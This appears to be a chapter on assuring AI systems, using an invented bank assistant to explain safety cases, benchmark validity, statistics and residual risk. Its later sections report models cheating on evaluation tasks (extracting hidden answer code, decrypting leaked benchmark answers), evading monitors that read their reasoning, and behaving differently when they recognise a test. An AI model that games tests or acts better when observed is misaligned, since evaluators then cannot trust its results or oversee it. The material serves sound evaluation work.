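Softserve divided one broad question into parts that it could check separately. An assurance case does this for a whole system and records how the parts fit together. Its best-known form is the safety case, which Hawkins traces to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988.

Lee and colleagues build a safety case from claims, evidence and arguments. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also includes scope in a safety case, which is the set of conditions under which the case holds. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail.

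Here is part of a case for the invented bank. A full version would also deal with customers in debt and other harms.

- Top claim: the assistant is safe enough to answer logged-in customers' questions in English about accounts, cards and fees, at 100,000 conversations a month.
  - Argument: the bank has listed the harms that matter, and each stays within its limit.
  - Claim 1: at most 0.2% of the answers that reach customers misstate a fee.
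    - Argument: the price check compares every fee in a draft answer with a correct price list.
    - Evidence: the check stopped all 30 misstated fees when the bank reran its 2,000 questions.
    - Defeater: the bank built the check after seeing those 30 answers. Reply: test it on 2,000 new questions (not yet done).
    - Defeater: if someone loads last year's price list, the assistant and the check will agree on the wrong fee. Reply: a second employee compares each new list with the published prices.
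  - Claim 2: at most 1% of the answers that reach customers are wrong in any way.
    - Evidence: 10 wrong answers out of 2,000 got through.
    - Defeater: staff marked the answers and may have missed errors. Reply: a second team marks them separately.
  - Claim 3: at most one conversation in a million discloses another customer's data.
    - Argument: the assistant cannot disclose records that it cannot read.
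    - Evidence: a review of the look-up's code, and attempts by security testers to reach other accounts.
    - Defeater: the system may confuse two customers who log in at the same moment. Reply: test it under heavy traffic (not yet done).
  - Claim 4: the list of harms leaves out nothing serious.
    - Evidence: interviews with call-centre staff and a debt adviser, and a year of complaints.
    - Defeater: nobody asked customers who write in Polish. Reply: pass their questions to staff for now.
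  - Claim 5: customers use the same system that the bank tested.
    - Evidence: a record of the version of each part.
    - Defeater: the technology company may update the model. Reply: its contract requires notice, and the bank repeats the tests.

Claims 4 and 5 are easy to forget because they do not describe a harm. Without them, the first three claims could all be true while the top claim was false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, therefore recommend showing that a list is complete whenever an argument relies on it.

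Overall confidence also falls quickly as a case adds claims that must all be true. If the top claim needs all five sub-claims, and the bank is 95% confident in each independently of the others, its confidence that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. To reach 95% overall, it would need about 99% in each. In a small part of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each of seven components to reach 95% overall. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures where the evidence depends on judgements about the future. Each argument can be weaker if several separate arguments support the same claim.

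### Looking for reasons to doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as complaints showing that 300 customers were told a wrong fee last month. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. The bank's reuse of its 2,000 questions is an example, because the price check may work well but the old questions are a poor test of it.

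They also recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure of this is

(P(E given C) − P(E given not C)) / (P(E given C) + P(E given not C)),

where C is the claim, E is the evidence and P is probability. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for evidence that fits both possibilities, and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose the assistant discloses no one else's data in 2,000 test conversations. If the true rate is one in a million, the chance of this result is about 99.8%. If the true rate is one in 10,000, which would mean ten disclosures a month, the chance is still about 82%. The measure is only 0.1, so the test barely helps distinguish a safe assistant from a dangerous one. By contrast, 2,000 new answers without a misstated fee would be very strong evidence that the price check has an effect, because without it about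 30 of them should be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting numbers on these probabilities. Asking the question informally is often enough to expose weak evidence.

The bank will not be able to remove every doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, provided that the people who write the case have examined each remaining doubt and made a deliberate decision about it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record of the reasons for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how much damage it could do. The record matters most when someone dismisses a defeater, because a reviewer can then check why.

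### Confirmation bias

The bank's project team wants the assistant to go live and can use an assurance case to collect reasons for launching it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued in several papers that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook the rest. Hawkins summarises two related complaints, that engineers often write the case after finishing the design and that the work can become an exercise in producing documents.

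The loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how badly a safety case can fail. Fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the aircraft's manufacturers took four years to write a safety case that called it safe. They left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and did not involve the crews and engineers who worked with it. Haddon-Cave calls such cases "self-fulfilling prophesies", but he considers safety cases invaluable when used properly. He wants them to be shorter and written in-house with operators' help, and would rename them "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming safety.

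Others would build the challenge into the method. Hawkins has the case's writers stop at each level of the argument and look for reasons it might be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws. Using outsiders this way is compatible with Haddon-Cave's preference for cases written in-house. The bank's own staff should write the case because they know the assistant best, and people with no stake in the launch should challenge it.

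These measures probably reduce the bias, but they are unlikely to remove it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, concede that the criticism is credible and that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. All three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so their concession carries some weight. They add that hardly any safety activity has better evidence, and that safety cases are best compared with other ways of spending the same money.

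In a System Safety Mailing List discussion (2014), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin questioned how serious the bias is, asking why it does not severely impair the work of engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the US regulator's behalf. It may affect them less because they work largely from detailed rules, which leave them less freedom to pick favourable evidence. If so, the example supports fixed requirements more than it supports safety cases.

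### Open-ended assessment and fixed requirements

The CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) separates compliance assurance, which checks a system against an existing standard, from risk assurance, which is an open-ended examination of how a system works and what harm it could do. Compliance assurance suits problems that occur in many products, where people agree on what counts as good enough. Its results are easier to compare and to explain to outsiders. Risk assurance suits new uses and harms that depend on the setting, but it takes more judgement, and two assessors may focus on different risks.

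The bank needs both. A checklist can cover whether the look-up refuses anyone who is not logged in, because that question has a fixed answer. But how a customer in debt might misread a sentence about overdrafts is an open question, and a checklist written for all chatbots would probably miss it.

Fixed requirements also have to address the relevant risk. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) observes that the standard does not specify the measurements needed to show that a model's risk is within an acceptable limit. MLCommons was announcing its own testing programme, so it had a reason to stress this gap, but the gap is real. The bank could meet every requirement for managing AI and still quote the wrong fee.

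Kim and colleagues' framework combines the two approaches. The assessor first interviews people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects, about every stage from the original idea to monitoring. The assessor then grades each topic on a fixed four-step scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading", once for how people did the work and once for the results. The final report gives the system one of four overall grades, the lowest of which means the assessor did not get enough access to judge. All topics have equal weight, which would not suit the bank, because it considers disclosing an account far worse than misstating a fee.

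The validation was small. The researchers interviewed 11 people about two systems, then gave six experts a ten-minute presentation on the framework and asked for their opinions. The interviews did turn up real problems. The designer of a document-tagging tool said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for". But the researchers did not collect data on how either system performed, so they have hardly tested the half of the scale that grades outcomes. They also did not compare the framework with ordinary methods. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

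### Who may accept the risk

Somebody still has to decide whether 200 misstated fees a month are acceptable. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a similar decision for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. An assistant that only explains fees would normally fall outside Article 9, but the requirement is a useful model.

Article 9 requires the provider, roughly the developer, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider must remove or reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give deployers the information they need. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must then be "judged to be acceptable". The overall test matters because several small risks can add up to a large one. The article also requires testing against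 measures and thresholds defined in advance. Otherwise, a bank that found 2% of answers were wrong could then set its limit at 2%.

The article gives no number and does not specify who judges. The provider has the duty to manage the risk, so it judges its own product first, and the authorities can challenge that judgement later. This is practical because the provider knows the system best, but the provider also has an obvious interest in the answer.

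The bank has the same conflict, because it saves money on staff while its customers bear most of the harm. Engineers can estimate the error rate, but this does not entitle them to accept it on customers' behalf. A senior manager who does not run the project would be a better person to decide, after hearing from complaints staff and customers. The bank could also promise to refund every charge that results from a wrong answer. It would then pay for a loose limit itself, provided that customers notice the errors and claim. A refund cannot undo the disclosure of someone's account details, and that person may never have chosen to use the assistant. The bank should therefore have the least freedom when it sets its limit on disclosures, and data protection law already restricts what it may decide.

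## Measuring capabilities and limitations reliably

The bank has set a limit of 1% for wrong answers that reach customers, so it needs to know how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose it draws 600 new questions at random from last month's conversations and puts them to the assistant. Staff mark the draft answers before the price check runs, to measure the assistant separately from its safeguards. They find 12 wrong answers, or 2%, the same rate as in the first test of 2,000 questions. None of the 12 is severe. The bank calls an error severe if it could do serious harm, for example by disclosing another customer's balance or telling someone in debt to stop paying.

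The 2% could still be misleading. The questions may not resemble what customers ask, the staff may have marked answers incorrectly, or the model's training data may have included the questions. Even a faultless test of 600 questions leaves considerable uncertainty about the true rate.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or risk it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a trait such as personality directly and have to infer it from people's answers. AI testers have the same difficulty with "reasoning" or "safety". They usually rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

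*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The team started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them down by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts examine the rest. For each benchmark, the experts asked what it was meant to measure, what task it set, how it was scored and what its creators concluded. GSM8K, for example, is a popular set of school maths problems meant to measure mathematical reasoning in several steps. Models are scored by whether their final number is exactly right. A high score is good evidence of ability in school arithmetic, but much weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general.

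Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These percentages are approximate. Only 46 papers had two reviewers, and the reviewers' agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. But the figure for statistical testing is so low that better reviewing would hardly change the conclusion.

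Testers can detect poor validity by comparing a test with other measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two checks that psychologists have used since the 1950s. The first, convergent validity, is that scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together. The second, discriminant validity, is that those scores should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities. If a maths benchmark ranks models exactly as a reading benchmark does, it may be measuring reading. The bank could check whether versions of the assistant that do well on its test also draw fewer complaints in use. If they don't, the test probably misses the problems customers complain about.

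A test can also accidentally measure a skill it wasn't meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required answers in a special format, which some models have trouble producing even when their answer is right. If the bank's marking program accepted "£5.00" but not "five pounds", part of the 2% would be errors no customer would notice.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the initial public draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on language model tests that software runs and scores. The draft aims to make these tests more valid, transparent and reproducible, and was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST admits that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the practices as voluntary, so a buyer may still receive test reports that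 don't follow them.

A later document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, refers readers to AI 800-2 for tests of agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Such tests involve extra questions about the software around the model and how consistently the agent succeeds. The NAAIMES document does not cover how to build a new test or interpret its results.

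### Questions that resemble real use

The questions in a test are a sample from a much larger set, and if the sample is unrepresentative, the score is a poor guide to how a model would do on the rest. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American maths contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score does not predict how it handles larger ones. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 12.3% relied entirely on readily available material and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% drew any of their questions at random.

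The bank could make the same mistake by letting staff pick the questions. They would tend to choose clear ones, while a real customer may write "y was i chrgd twice" without saying which card. A random sample of real conversations avoids this, but it includes few examples of rare problems. If 1% of conversations come from customers in debt, a sample of 600 will contain about six of them, which is too few to draw conclusions from.

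The bank can add 200 questions from customers in debt and report the results for those questions separately. If it wants a single overall figure, it should count them for only 1% of the total. Otherwise customers in debt would be overrepresented.

Comparing the test questions with live ones by topic, length and language usually reveals the fault. Breaking errors down by group also helps, because an average error rate of 2% can hide a rate of 10% in one group. Bean and colleagues also recommend asking each question in several ways, since small changes in wording can alter a model's answer. Live questions may also change from one month to the next, particularly if the bank launches a new card.

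### Marking the answers

Most benchmarks in the review (81.3%) used exact matching for at least part of their scoring. Exact matching works when the answer is a date or a number, but a correct free-text answer can be worded in many ways. The best tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models, and 17.1% of the benchmarks used one for some of their scoring.

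A model that marks answers makes mistakes of its own, and these distort the results most when real errors are rare. Suppose the bank's marking model misses a fifth of the wrong answers and fails 1% of the right ones. If the assistant's true error rate is 2%, the marking model will be correct about 98.6% of the time, but it will fail about 2.6% of answers, and nearly four in ten of those will be right. At an error rate as low as the bank's 0.2% limit for misstated fees, false alarms would far outnumber real errors. Staff should therefore check every answer the model fails and a random sample of those it passes.

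Agents can also get a correct result without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, tried to measure which software tasks OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, which it found more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Anyone who checked only the final answer would have recorded a success, so testers need to examine how the agent reached the answer.

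Corrections to scoring can change a published figure considerably. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the model's published hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance. The correction may well have been right, but a buyer cannot make much use of either figure without knowing which questions OpenAI asked and what it counted as a hallucination.

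### Measuring how often a model guesses

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) does define the term. This benchmark measures whether a model guesses when it does not know the answer, a limitation that matters to the bank. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and business. Models answer without documents or search tools, under instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

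Jackson and colleagues, who work at the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, calculate two main figures:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Here c is the number of correct answers, p partly correct, i incorrect and a not attempted. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It differs from the share of all answers that are wrong, as three invented models show.

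| Invented model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 68 |
| B | 40 | 3 | 57 | 5% | 37 |
| C | 20 | 16 | 64 | 20% | 4 |

Model C guesses far less readily than model A but gives more wrong answers, because it knows so much less.

The real differences between leading models are large. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, although Astra ranked second of all the models in accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, lists 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. The gap of more than 50 points is too large to ignore, even though the OpenAI models ran at maximum effort and the Google models at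 medium and high effort.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answered 79% of questions correctly. These figures imply that it answered about 12% wrongly, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. It leads because it answers more questions correctly, although it guesses about as often as GPT-6.2 Astra when it lacks the answer.

A model can reduce its hallucination rate by refusing to answer, but this makes it less useful. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 they first tested. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models each answered 38.8% of questions correctly, but one hallucinated on 30% and the other on about 59%, because the first declined to answer more often. Three other models declined about half of the questions, which would frustrate users of a customer-service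 assistant.

AA-Omniscience has its own weaknesses as evidence for the bank. All its questions are in English, an OpenAI model wrote them, and they test what a model remembers, whereas the bank's assistant can look up a price list. Artificial Analysis also runs τ³-Banking, a test in which agents search a large collection of documents and use tools to deal with realistic customer requests. It is much closer to the bank's work and would help compare models, but it contains none of this bank's fees. The bank can still copy AA-Omniscience's method by asking its assistant about cards the bank doesn't offer and counting how often it invents the details.

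### What 600 answers can show

If the bank drew another 600 questions from the same month, it would probably not find exactly 12 errors again. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For a proportion such as an error rate, a good choice is the Wilson interval, named after the American statistician Edwin Wilson:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the measured rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.02 and n = 600, the interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.5%. If the bank repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. In a month of 100,000 conversations, the assistant could plausibly produce from 1,100 to 3,500 wrong drafts. Even the lower end of the interval is above the bank's 1% limit, so the bank needs safeguards.

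Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n). It works badly when errors are rare, and when a test finds no errors it gives an interval of zero width, as if the bank could be certain that none would ever occur.

The bank found no severe errors in 600 test cases, so it can estimate an upper limit on the true rate with the rule of three. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no severe errors in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when r is roughly 3/n, which is therefore the upper limit at 95% confidence. For 600 cases the limit is 0.5%, so the test is compatible with up to 500 severe errors in the bank's 100,000 monthly conversations. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the bank would need about 300,000 test cases without a severe error. That is three months of conversations, all of which somebody would have to mark correctly.

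Comparisons need more data than people tend to expect. Suppose a rival supplier's assistant makes 18 errors on its own sample of 600 of the bank's questions, or 3%. It looks clearly worse, with half as many errors again. But the 95% interval for the difference is

0.01 ± 1.96 √(0.02 × 0.98/600 + 0.03 × 0.97/600),

which runs from about −0.8 to +2.8 percentage points. Because the interval includes zero, the bank cannot rank the rival below its own assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 2% and 3%, it would need about 3,800 questions for each.

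Giving both assistants the same questions would take less work. Suppose the rival fails on the 12 questions that defeated the bank's assistant and on six others. The interval for the difference then shrinks to about 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points, because neither assistant could have received harder questions than the other. The bank could then say that the rival is worse, even though it failed only six more questions.

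All these calculations assume that the bank drew its cases at random and that they are independent. If the 600 cases were really 60 questions in ten wordings each, the true uncertainty would be much larger. A second NIST document, AI 800-3, covers statistical models that account for such structure, including differences in difficulty between questions. NIST tested these models on results from 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks, and found that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. However, no interval accounts for bad marking or unrepresentative questions, so even a narrow interval may miss the true value.

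### Reporting only the best result

A supplier can run every test properly and still mislead by choosing which results to publish. Suppose the bank tries ten versions of the assistant's instructions, all with a true error rate of 2%, on 600 questions each. By luck alone, the best version will make about seven errors on average, or 1.2%. If the bank reports only that version, it will claim an improvement that doesn't exist. Retesting that version on new questions would usually give a figure of about 2%.

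In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found a similar practice on Chatbot Arena, a popular website that ranks language models. Visitors enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. Singh and colleagues examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models from 42 providers, and found that the site let some providers test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

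To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Both scores had margins of error of about 20 points, so the difference was well within chance, but a provider that could publish the higher one would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The researchers also simulated choosing the best of more versions. This certainly biases the published score upward, but the paper gives inconsistent estimates of how much: about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

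Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. The experiment with identical copies is still persuasive because it does not depend on anyone's motives. The researchers recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a provider may test at once. A buyer can similarly ask a supplier how many versions and tests it tried before it got the figure in its brochure.

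### Contamination and tests that expire

Contamination occurs when a model has been exposed to the test questions or their answers before the test, usually in its training data. The model can then repeat an answer that it could not have worked out. Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They add that repeatedly trying to raise scores on a popular benchmark has much the same effect, because developers end up with techniques that suit that benchmark in particular. The usual sign is a lower score on new questions of the same kind. For example, models scored significantly lower on new problems that researchers wrote to resemble those in GSM8K.

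A model that can search the web during a test can also come across the answers. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information online, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the benchmark's answers had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and software discussions. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

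One remedy is to use material that did not exist when the developer trained the model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a cybersecurity test from software flaws that had become known in the previous three months. But new material is often scarce. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which a model predicts the outcomes of biology experiments, using 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. If a model predicted 14 of the 21 correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy would run from 45% to 83%, so the model might be no more accurate than a coin toss.

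Test makers can also keep most questions secret. Artificial Analysis has published only 10% of its original AA-Omniscience questions, chosen to match the rest. When version 1.1 launched in October 2026, the scores of 86 models on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, which is good evidence that the public questions had not yet given anyone an advantage. NIST has begun a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It starts with models that handle both images and text.

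Even a secret test stops being useful when models become too good at it. When several models get nearly everything right, the remaining differences may come mostly from faulty questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another cybersecurity test, so the test cannot measure any later improvement. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience. This lowered most models' scores although the models had not changed, so comparing scores from the old and new versions can falsely suggest a decline.

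SWE-bench Verified, once a standard measure of coding ability, had more than one of these problems. It consists of real programming tasks with automatic tests of each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Models had seen some of the tasks in training, which made scores too high, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which made scores too low. These errors would cancel out only by coincidence. The bank should likewise retire its 600 questions once its engineers have used them to improve the assistant.

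### What a model can do at its best

The bank is measuring the assistant's error rate in ordinary use, so it tests the assistant the way customers will use it. To find out whether a system can do something dangerous, testers have to get it to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation.

A single genuine success proves that a model has a capability, but a failure may mean that the model lacks the capability, that the tester prompted it badly, or that the model refused. Capability tests therefore give a lower bound on what the model can do. An attacker can keep trying, so a single test attempt can understate the risk. If a model completes a harmful task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will miss this 95% of the time, while one who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing at least one success.

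Testers elicit a capability well by improving the instructions, providing suitable tools, allowing repeated attempts and often removing safeguards that would hide it. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on the cybersecurity benchmarks without its production safeguards. It gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate, along with access to the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software. If scores keep rising as testers allow more attempts or improve the instructions, the elicitation was inadequate, because the highest score so far is unlikely to be the model's limit.

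Failing to find a danger is weak evidence that it is absent unless the search would probably have found it. Suppose the bank's security team thinks there is a 20% chance that an attacker could trick the assistant into disclosing someone's account details. If the team had a 60% chance of finding such a weakness when it existed, finding nothing would lower the probability of a weakness from 20% to about 9%. With only a 20% chance of finding it, the probability would fall to about 17%. Testers who report that they found no problems should therefore also explain how hard they looked and whether they could find a weakness planted on purpose.

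OpenAI makes a similar concession in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of that model's tests and limits. On 9 September 2026, it added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It named evaluation awareness as one of the things to consider alongside the results.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would if it believed the situation was real, so its test results may not show how it will behave in actual use.

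Recent models recognise tests more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This is a problem because testers often look for evaluation awareness in that same reasoning.

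Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness inside the model. Investigators with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because readers cannot tell from the 43% figure whether the model would behave worse outside a test, or by how much.

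Evaluators can measure part of the effect of test awareness by changing only what the model believes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that offered an opportunity to cheat, but in 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The comparison used a single artificial task, and peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. Telling a model that it is in a test may also affect it differently from a suspicion that it forms by itself.

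Evaluation awareness probably matters less for the bank's fee questions than for its security tests. An assistant that quotes an old fee because someone loaded the wrong price list will do so whether or not it recognises a test. But a model that behaves more carefully under observation could withhold another customer's details in every staged attack and then disclose them in a real one. The bank can reduce this risk by building its tests from real conversations and avoiding obviously invented names or implausible requests. It should also compare test results with a sample of live conversations to check whether the model behaves well only in tests.

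## Estimating the risk that remains, before and after release

In the test of 600 questions, 2% of the assistant's drafts were wrong, but customers see only the drafts that get past the bank's safeguards. To estimate how many wrong answers reach customers, the bank has to combine that error rate with a measurement of how often the safeguards miss a wrong draft.

### From test results to a monthly figure

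The price check can stop only wrong fees. Suppose the bank adds a second automated check that compares each draft with the bank's documents and sends any conflict to staff. Staff measure how well it works by planting errors, which means writing 50 wrong answers of different kinds and mixing them with ordinary drafts. The check catches 40 of the 50, or 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%.

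The central estimate of the residual risk is

100,000 answers × 2% wrong × 20% missed = 400 wrong answers a month.

That is 0.4% of all answers, well within the bank's limit of 1%. The bank's earlier estimate of 500 a month relied on the price check alone. The new estimate leaves out any benefit from the price check, because the bank hasn't yet tried it on new questions, so the true figure may be lower.

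Both percentages come from small tests. If both true rates are at the upper ends of their intervals, with an error rate of 3.46% and a second check that misses 33% of errors, about 1,140 wrong answers reach customers each month, which is over the limit. If both are at the lower ends, 1.15% and 11.2%, about 130 wrong answers reach customers each month.

It is tempting to call 130 to 1,140 a 95% interval, but the range is too wide for that. If the bank repeated its tests many times, each interval would miss the true value on the unfavourable side about 2.5% of the time. Both would miss on that side together only about once in 1,600 times, provided that the tests are independent. A better approximation treats the uncertainties as ratios. The unfavourable error rate is 1.73 times the central one, and the unfavourable miss rate is 1.65 times the central one. Together they give a ratio of

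exp(√((ln 1.73)² + (ln 1.65)²)) ≈ 2.1,

so the upper end is about 840 wrong answers a month. The same calculation in the other direction gives about 180. The wider range is still useful as a rough worst and best case, as long as the bank labels it that way.

Counting wrong answers also gives every error equal weight. If 390 of the 400 errors cost a customer £5 each and the other ten cost £500 each, those ten cause £5,000 of the £6,950 in losses. The bank should therefore estimate severe errors separately. Its test of 600 drafts is consistent with up to 500 severe errors a month, and it can't assume that the second check would stop 80% of them unless staff planted severe errors too.

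### Errors that are too easy, and checks that fail together

The range of 130 to 1,140 allows for luck in the two tests, but not for the possibility that the planted errors were unlike real ones. Staff who have to invent 50 wrong answers will tend to write obvious ones, such as a £50 fee for a £5 service. The assistant's own errors may be harder to spot, such as a correct fee for a slightly different account. If the check catches only 40% of real errors, 1,200 wrong answers a month reach customers, which is above the range.

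The bank can run the 12 wrong drafts from its earlier test through the check. If the check catches eight, its catch rate is 67%, but with only 12 cases the interval runs from 39% to 86%. A better remedy is to put new questions through the complete system and mark the answers, so that no multiplication is needed. Eight wrong answers to 2,000 questions would again give 0.4%, with an interval of about 200 to 790 wrong answers a month. The bank would then have good evidence that it meets the 1% limit, but it would have to mark 2,000 answers to get it.

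Two safeguards can also fail for the same reason. Suppose the bank adds a third check that also catches 80% of planted errors. If the second and third checks fail independently, only 4% of wrong drafts pass both, and 80 wrong answers a month reach customers. But if both compare drafts with the same outdated document, the third check might stop only a tenth of the 400 errors the second one misses each month, and 360 would still reach customers. The bank can find out how much the checks overlap by running both on the same errors and counting how many pass both.

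Errors that share a cause can also cluster in time. An average of 400 wrong answers a month could mean 50 in each of eleven months and 4,250 in the twelfth, when someone loads last year's price list. The annual total is the same as if there were 400 every month, but the bank would need enough staff to deal with the bad month.

### Risks without a frequency

Some risks have no useful record to count, including catastrophic misuse, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Even 36 months without a catastrophe offer little reassurance. By the rule of three, that history is compatible with a risk of up to about 8% a month, and models change so much that the earlier months may not be comparable with the next one.

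Assessors instead argue from what the model can do, what the safeguards would stop and how the model has behaved. An argument that a system cannot do something is strong when the design prevents it. The bank's assistant cannot empty a customer's account, because the bank has given it no means of moving money. The argument is weaker when it depends on a model's failures in tests. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

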